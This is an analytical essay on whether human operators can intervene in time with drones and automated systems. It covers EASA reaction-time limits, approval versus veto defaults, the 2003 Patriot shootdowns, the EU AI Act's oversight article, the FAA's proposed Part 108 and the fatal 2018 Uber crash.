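| Delay from the pilot's command to its execution | at most 5 s | at most 3 s |
| Suggested ability to manoeuvre | descend to a safe height in under a minute | turn by at least 3 degrees per second, climb or descend by at least 500 feet per minute |

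Five seconds is very little time to make a decision. Only about one in twenty of the controllers' approvals in 1992 came within 9 seconds. A pilot can act in 5 seconds if the decision has been made in advance, as with the collision warnings that tell airline pilots to climb or descend. EASA gives the example of a rule that the drone descends rapidly whenever another aircraft crosses an alert boundary below 1,000 feet, so the pilot only has to recognise the situation.

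Even if each step stays within its limit, the total can exceed the time available. For low-risk airspace, EASA considers it adequate to receive traffic positions every 5 seconds with a delay of 10 seconds if the pilot reacts to aircraft 3 nautical miles away. A light aircraft at 100 knots and a drone approaching it at 20 knots would close that distance in 90 seconds. If every step took the maximum time allowed, 5 seconds would pass before the next position report, 10 while it was transmitted, 5 while the drone executed the command and 60 during the descent, leaving the pilot 10 seconds to react. At a closing speed of 135 knots, the pilot would have no time left. This estimate is cautious because the danger may pass before the drone finishes descending, but it shows why an applicant should add up the steps for the fastest traffic in the area.

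In September 2025, EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) introduced SORA 2.5 but kept SORA 2.0, which contains these limits, in force.

### Letting the drone wait for a delayed pilot

A drone that can avoid traffic by itself can act when its pilot is late, but it has to determine how long to wait. If it turns at once, it may override a better command already on its way from the pilot. If it waits too long, neither the drone nor the pilot can avoid the other aircraft.

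Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control for Unmanned Aircraft*, designed software that makes this choice every second. It considers the other aircraft's relative position, height, speed and direction, and the chance that it will turn, climb or change speed. Waiting for one second earns a reward of

1 − min(1,220 / h, 122 / v)

where h is the predicted horizontal miss distance and v the vertical separation, both in metres. The reward is positive unless the other aircraft is within both limits, 1,220 metres horizontally and 122 metres vertically. Starting an avoiding manoeuvre earns nothing and ends the calculation. The drone should therefore wait as long as the expected total of present and future rewards is above zero.

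The researchers calculated waiting times in advance for a drone flying at 55 metres per second with a faster aircraft within about 1,500 metres. The times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds and were between 5 and 10 in most situations. The link's round-trip delay averaged 5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3. About half of all messages would arrive within 5 seconds and 95 per cent within 10, so the delay largely determines whether the pilot can intervene.

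In the simulation, the drone kept waiting if the calculated time was at least 4 seconds and the software predicted no dangerous approach in the near future. Otherwise the onboard system took over. When a delayed command arrived, the drone carried it out if it was still safe. If not, the software looked for a safe manoeuvre in the direction the pilot had chosen, then for one in the same plane (horizontal or vertical), and finally for any safe manoeuvre.

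Tabassum and Bai used 10,000 simulated four-minute encounters to compare this arrangement with one that never waited. A mathematical model replaced the pilot.

| With varying link delay | Never waits | Waits if safe |
|---|---|---|
| Times the onboard system took over because no command had arrived | 87,153 | 10,278 |
| Pilot commands received | 793,529 | 921,993 |
| Available pilot commands overruled | 7,564 | 0 |
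| Late commands replaced by a similar safe manoeuvre | 0 | 68,019 |

No encounter led to a near mid-air collision, which in this study meant coming within 500 feet horizontally and 120 feet vertically. On average, 84 per cent of the replacement manoeuvres went in the direction the pilot had wanted, and the rest stayed in the same plane, so the pilot's intentions had more influence when the drone waited.

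The effect on safety is less clear. Fewer encounters broke the "well clear" limits when the drone waited, but the researchers' estimate of the risk per flight hour rose by about a fifth, from 2.36 to 2.81 in ten million. They considered the increase acceptable because both values count as "remote" in an FAA safety handbook.

That category is weak evidence, because the calculation divides the share of time that the aircraft spent too close together by the total number of hours simulated. Doubling the number of encounters would halve the result without making any flight safer. Multiplying by the 667 simulated hours recovers the original share, which was 0.016 per cent of the time without waiting and 0.019 per cent with it, or roughly 380 and 450 seconds across all 10,000 encounters. The violations were mostly slight and brief, but waiting seems to have reduced safety slightly.

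The waiting time is also too short for a whole human decision. A pilot who first learns of the other aircraft when the drone starts its wait of 5 to 10 seconds would have to get a command back to it within that time, including the link delay. Few of the controllers in 1992 would have managed this. The wait can help a pilot who has followed the situation for some time and whose command is merely late. If the pilot has noticed nothing, the onboard system remains the protection.

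### A warning before the herd runs

Wildlife filming gives an operator more time, because animals usually show that they are uneasy before they run. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) presents software that counts the animals with raised heads in a drone's pictures of a herd. If more than 30 per cent of the herd are alert in three successive pictures, the software warns the operator, who can slow the drone, stop it or move it away.

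The researchers ran the software on recordings of seven flights over zebras, giraffes and wild horses. The animals fled in four of them, and the first warning would have come 22, 38, 53 and 91 seconds before they fled. Kline and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that the operator would act within 5 seconds, which is faster than almost all of the controllers' responses in 1992. The next table shows how much of each warning would remain with slower operators.

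| Warning before the herd fled | Left after 5 s (assumed) | Left after 17.7 s (controllers' mean) | Left after 30 s (controllers' 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 17 s | 4 s | none |
| 38 s | 33 s | 20 s | 8 s |
| 53 s | 48 s | 35 s | 23 s |
| 91 s | 86 s | 73 s | 61 s |

The remaining time must cover the link delay, the drone's change of speed or direction, and however long the animals take to calm down. An operator who took as long to react as the controllers did on average would have almost no time left in the shortest case, even though the mean warning is 51 seconds. Moving a drone away from zebras is a simpler decision than judging a manoeuvre among airliners, so a trained operator may well be faster. But the operator may be busy flying the drone or choosing what to film.

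Computing speed matters little here. The software takes 24 milliseconds per picture with a graphics processor and 927 without one, and even the slower time is only 4 per cent of the shortest warning. The researchers wanted to process each picture within 33 milliseconds to keep up with the video, but an operator with 22 seconds to act would hardly notice if it took longer.

With the assumed 5-second response, Kline and colleagues projected that disturbed behaviour would last an average of 1 second per flight, compared with 14 seconds on the flights steered by hand. The projection assumes that the animals would have settled once the drone backed off. The researchers acknowledge that the recordings cannot confirm this, because the drone never responded to a warning in them. They also suggest raising the threshold to about 50 per cent for herds used to people and lowering it to 20 per cent for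 others. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning, but also causes more interruptions when animals are only looking around.

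## What these times allow human oversight to do

If an operator can't respond within the available time, stepping in will not prevent the harm, even when a company or regulator has made that operator responsible for the flight. Oversight of this kind is only nominal. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person who oversees a vehicle by intervening can prevent harm only if the correction takes effect within the available time.
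2. Some failures develop faster than a person and a radio link can respond.
3. In those failures, a human on the loop cannot prevent the harm, whatever the rules require.

### How far the argument holds

A response that comes too late to prevent an accident can still limit the harm, even though the premise about available time is true almost by definition. In the example of the drone braking for an obstacle, the drone stops in time if the operator's reaction and the link delay together take no more than 1.5 seconds. If they take 2 seconds, it hits the obstacle at half its original speed, with a quarter of its kinetic energy. A late response can also prevent the next accident. After the first Amazon drone hit the crane, a response could have kept the second from hitting it too.

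There is good evidence that some failures happen too fast for people to stop. Someone waiting for a light to come on needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when it does, and the round trip over a complete command link through a geostationary satellite adds about 1.4 seconds. An operator on such a link cannot stop a failure that does its damage within a second and a half.

Above a few seconds there is no sharp limit, because the time an operator needs depends on what they were attending to. A NASA simulation with military drone pilots showed that ten seconds can be enough for an operator who has been following the situation and far too little for one who has been busy with another drone. A failure is therefore "too fast" when a particular operator, in a particular state of attention, has little chance of responding in time.

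The conclusion follows for a person who can only intervene during the event, but "whatever the rules require" is too strong. Requiring a supervisor for every drone gives that person no extra time, but a lower speed limit or an earlier alert does. Rules can also have a person decide before the flight, or give the urgent decision to a machine.

### Deciding before the flight

A planner can take days to decide whether to forbid flights near a hospital's helipad, so reaction time does not limit the decision. The FAA relies partly on such decisions in Part 108, its proposed rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would need approval for each area they intend to fly in. They would have to specify the area's boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights, and the take-off and landing sites. They would also need procedures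 in case the control link is lost.

The weakness of early decisions is that circumstances change. Amazon's ground check in Arizona was almost three hours old when the first drone hit the crane. Suppose that something invalidates such a check at random, once every 20 hours on average. The chance that the check is out of date after t hours is

1 − e^(−t/20)

This is 2.5 per cent after half an hour and 14 per cent after three hours. An approval should therefore expire, and sooner where conditions change quickly. But every renewal takes someone's attention, and with enough drones the renewals would form their own queue.

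Limits set in advance also depend on what planners can measure. The proposed rule grades risk mainly by population density. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the public comments, reports that drone companies objected because a fenced construction site can be safe to fly over even in a crowded city. A group of operators also complained that approving every area separately "effectively becomes another waiver system". More general criteria would be quicker to apply but would fit individual sites less well.

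### Slowing down, hovering and waiting

A vehicle can also give its operator more time by slowing down. If an obstacle comes into view at distance D, and the drone flies at speed v and brakes at rate b, the time left for the operator and the link is

D/v − v/(2b)

With 70 metres of visibility and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the results are as follows:

| Speed | Time left for operator and link |
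|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 1.5 s |
| 15 m/s | 3.2 s |
| 10 m/s | 6.0 s |
| 5 m/s | 13.5 s |

Halving the speed from 20 to 10 metres per second quadruples the time available to react, because the drone takes longer to cover the distance and needs less distance to stop. It also doubles the journey time, so a company would want its drones to slow down only where obstacles are likely.

A drone that can hover might wait until somebody answers. This works for many problems that are not urgent, but hovering drains the battery, and the drone may not have enough charge left to get home. It also stays in the way of any aircraft coming towards it. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover and has to circle, which takes it through more airspace.

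Waiting becomes more dangerous when many vehicles do it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but that a surge of requests had created a backlog. Stopping was a cautious choice for each car, but the cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion, possibly hindering emergency vehicles as well.

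A designer therefore has to decide how long a vehicle may wait and what it does when nobody has answered by then.

### Leaving urgent decisions to automation

Automation can make the decisions that must be made within seconds and leave people the ones that can wait for minutes. *GURU* traces one such design, the Simplex architecture, to work published by Sha in 2001. A complex controller runs the vehicle while the vehicle stays well within safe limits. If the vehicle nears those limits, a simpler, verified controller takes over. In GURU's own design, machine-learning models propose actions, a separate set of rules blocks any that would break a fixed limit, and people set the goals and can override the system.

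In this arrangement, people decide in advance what counts as safe. They might set a minimum distance between aircraft, which the software then enforces faster than any operator could.

If a drone completes an avoiding turn in two seconds, its operator will usually learn of the turn too late to reject it, which makes the right to override much less useful. People can control such manoeuvres only by designing and testing the software, studying what it did, and grounding the drones if it did something wrong.

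Automation can also fail in many vehicles at once. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about digital controls is a software fault that every identical copy shares. A programming error could send a hundred drones the wrong way in the same situation, whereas a tired pilot endangers one aircraft. The usual defence is a backup with a different design, which costs more to build and test.

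The software also has to detect the danger. According to the FAA, drones under Part 108 would automatically avoid "cooperating" aircraft and give way to all crewed aircraft that broadcast their position through ADS-B. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to the drones. The exceptions to this include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport and those over the most densely populated areas.

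In such cases the other pilot has to react in time. DLA Piper reports that pilots' associations objected because the rule would also forbid drones to broadcast by ADS-B, so a pilot might have to spot one by eye. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for seeing and avoiding another aircraft. In that time, an aircraft flying at 100 knots and a drone approaching it at 20 metres per second together cover about 890 metres. From that distance, a drone one metre across looks as small as a one-millimetre dot 90 centimetres away, and many pilots would not see it soon enough.

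### Approval and veto when the person is late

If the operator responds too late, a machine that needs approval may fail to take a necessary action, while one that acts unless vetoed may take a wrong action.

A simple model shows which default is better. Let L be the probability that the operator answers too late, and q the probability that the machine's proposed action is right. Let M be the harm from missing a necessary action and W the harm from a wrong one. If operators who answer in time always decide correctly, the expected harm is

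with approval: L × q × M

with a veto: L × (1 − q) × W

The veto is better if W/M is less than q/(1 − q). This condition does not include L, so although slow operators increase the expected harm under both arrangements, they do not affect which one is better. That depends on how reliable the machine is and how bad the two kinds of mistake are.

If a drone's proposed manoeuvres are right 95 per cent of the time, giving the human a veto is better than requiring approval unless a wrong manoeuvre does more than 19 times as much harm as a missed one. An unnecessary turn usually uses a little time and battery charge, while a missed one can mean a collision, so the drone should turn by default. Dropping a parcel in an unplanned place should wait for approval, because the parcel might hit somebody and the drone can usually carry it home instead.

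On a single flight, a drone can take some actions unless the operator vetoes them and wait for approval before taking others. It might turn away from traffic without permission but ask before it lands in a field. As a rough guide, a veto is better suited to actions that the operator can reverse.

In the model, people who answer in time always decide correctly. This is optimistic, since the students Wohleber and colleagues tested trusted the software's advice too much at first. If operators accept every proposal, requiring their approval leads to the same decisions as giving them a veto, only later. L may also differ between the two arrangements. People who know that nothing will happen without their approval have a reason to answer, whereas people with a veto may let a proposal pass without looking at it.

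### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence is the hardest case, because firing at a friendly aircraft and failing to stop an attack can both kill, and the attacker has an incentive to leave the defender as little time as possible. The Patriot, a US ground-based missile system, can fire automatically or only with its crew's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

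In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the first of these accidents. A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for identification, got no reply and fired.

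The crew had about one minute to decide, which is longer than nearly all the response times of the controllers who judged a computer's proposals in 1992. They had enough time to act but lacked a good way to check whether the computer was right. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat and included little on false alarms. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But if the missile had been real, the crew could have been killed while they waited.

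The other shootdown killed a US Navy pilot. Paul Scharre, who has worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, describes it in his book *Army of None* (2018). A battery's computer showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers into a ready state but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as it could. The officer acted as if the weapon needed approval to fire, but the people present could only veto a launch, and they did not know that they had to.

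In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot missile system had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. That design makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board called for crews to be more involved.

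These figures also suggest when firing by default might be justified. The Patriots engaged nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 82 per cent of their engagements were against real missiles. If that were the machine's reliability q, firing unless a human vetoed it would be better only if hitting a friendly aircraft did less than 4.5 times as much harm as letting a missile through. This is only an illustration, because 11 engagements are very few and crews had a part in some of the decisions. But the threshold depends heavily on the traffic. With 200 incoming missiles and the same two mistakes, it would rise to 100. A default that suits a mass attack can therefore be wrong when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

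### Human control in military policy and the UN talks

US military policy allows some automatic defence. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Autonomous weapons generally need an extra review by senior officials, but the directive exempts certain supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It defines a supervised weapon as one that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In effect, the total response time must be shorter than the time available, although the directive gives no figure in seconds.

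The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed stricter rules in 2021. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of their use, together with human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation".

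Limits on when and where a weapon can operate let a commander decide before it is active, while there is still time to think. Shorter periods are more useful, because a road used only by military vehicles at noon may be full of refugees by evening. The requirement for timely intervention is much harder to meet. An operator has almost no time to intervene when a weapon must hit an incoming missile within seconds, so a strict interpretation would exclude some defensive systems that armed forces already use, while a loose one would accept a stop button that nobody could press in time.

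Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and it is still undecided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

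Other reports stressed what the meeting failed to achieve. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to US and Russian opposition. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries would keep talking until 2028. These accounts are compatible, since governments can draft rules without having agreed to negotiate a treaty.

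### Response times in civilian rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to monitor it, detect anomalies and decide not to use its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

The article sets no maximum response time. It also assumes that a safe state exists and that the system can reach it. A factory robot can often do so by stopping, but a fixed-wing drone has to land or circle, which may take too long to avoid the danger.

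The oversight duties do not apply yet. The law that amended the Act on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for the products in Annex I (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to many drones. Section B of Annex I includes unmanned aircraft covered by EU aviation safety law, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Article 14 is not one of them, but the Commission must take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

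The US limit of one small drone per pilot also applies to the observers who help pilots keep watch, according to the rule's text in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. The FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* page lists it among the limits the agency can waive. Under this limit, no drone has to wait while its pilot helps another. But a pilot can still be looking elsewhere when the battery fails, and the limit sets no deadline for noticing.

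Part 108 would replace the fixed number with a judgement. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a lawyer's summary of the proposal, explains that a flight coordinator, who watches the flights and steps in when necessary, could have only as many drones as they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would individually evaluate proposals to fly several drones. A company with a package delivery permit could have up to 100 drones active at a time, but that limit applies to the company's fleet, not to each coordinator.

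| Rule or guidance | What it requires of human oversight | Maximum response time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can monitor, override and stop the system | None |
| US rule for small drones | One drone per pilot without a waiver | None |
| Proposed Part 108 | No more drones per coordinator than they can safely manage | None in the FAA's fact sheet |
| US Directive 3000.09, supervised weapons | Operators can stop the weapon before unacceptable damage | None |
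| EASA's SORA guidance, medium-risk airspace | The pilot decides on a manoeuvre after a warning | 5 s |

A single response-time limit would not suit all drones. Ten seconds would be stricter than necessary for a drone that can hover over an empty field, but too long for one that is five seconds from a collision. The US Department of Transportation describes Part 108 as performance-based, meaning that it sets the required results and lets companies choose how to achieve them. That approach would suit response times well if companies had to show how often their coordinators' total response time stays within the time available. A general duty to manage drones "safely" does not ensure that anyone makes this comparison.

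The final version of Part 108 was still under review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline. Ryan reports that the FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and reopened the comment period in January 2026 to ask again about right of way and the equipment that makes aircraft visible to one another. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

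Under the proposal, coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system and could not steer the drone. Some commenters wanted more human control, and DLA Piper reports the objection that the proposal removes human intervention as a safety backstop. Whether it removes a useful backstop depends on the emergency. Steering by hand would rarely help a coordinator who notices a conflict ten seconds before a collision, and it would be risky over a slow link. It could help greatly when a drone has minutes of battery left and its software cannot find a place to land.

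The drone news site DroneXL (2025) published a counter-proposal that would keep a certified remote pilot in charge of simple, low-risk flights, with no coordinator or operations supervisor. Trained observers could help the pilot watch for other aircraft. This seems reasonable for a single drone inspecting a bridge, but it would not work for a delivery fleet, which would lose most of its savings if every drone needed its own pilot.

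### Blame for what nobody had time to stop

A person who cannot prevent an accident may still have to answer for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a system they barely controlled fails.

In March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system sounded an alarm only 0.2 seconds before it. Nobody can brake in response to an alarm that late. But the safety driver's job was to watch the road, and drivers in the takeover studies needed two to three seconds on average to act in urgent situations. An attentive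 driver would therefore probably have had time to brake or steer.

The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the investigators named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

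The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness also doesn't give overseers more time, and the Patriot crew would have had only a minute to decide even if they had known all about automation bias.

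Nilsson writes that Part 108 would shift responsibility for safety from the individual remote pilot to the organisation, with an operations supervisor in charge of compliance and training. A company can change the alarms, the staffing and the number of drones per person, so it has more power than a coordinator to make timely intervention possible.

Investigators would still need to know how much time the coordinator had. According to the FAA's fact sheet, operators would have to record each flight's path and duration and the names of the people assigned to it. They would also have to report unplanned landings and losses of control or communication. The fact sheet does not mention recording the time of each alert or of the coordinator's first response. Without those times, a coordinator who ignored a warning for a minute could look the same in the records as one who received it a second before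 the crash.
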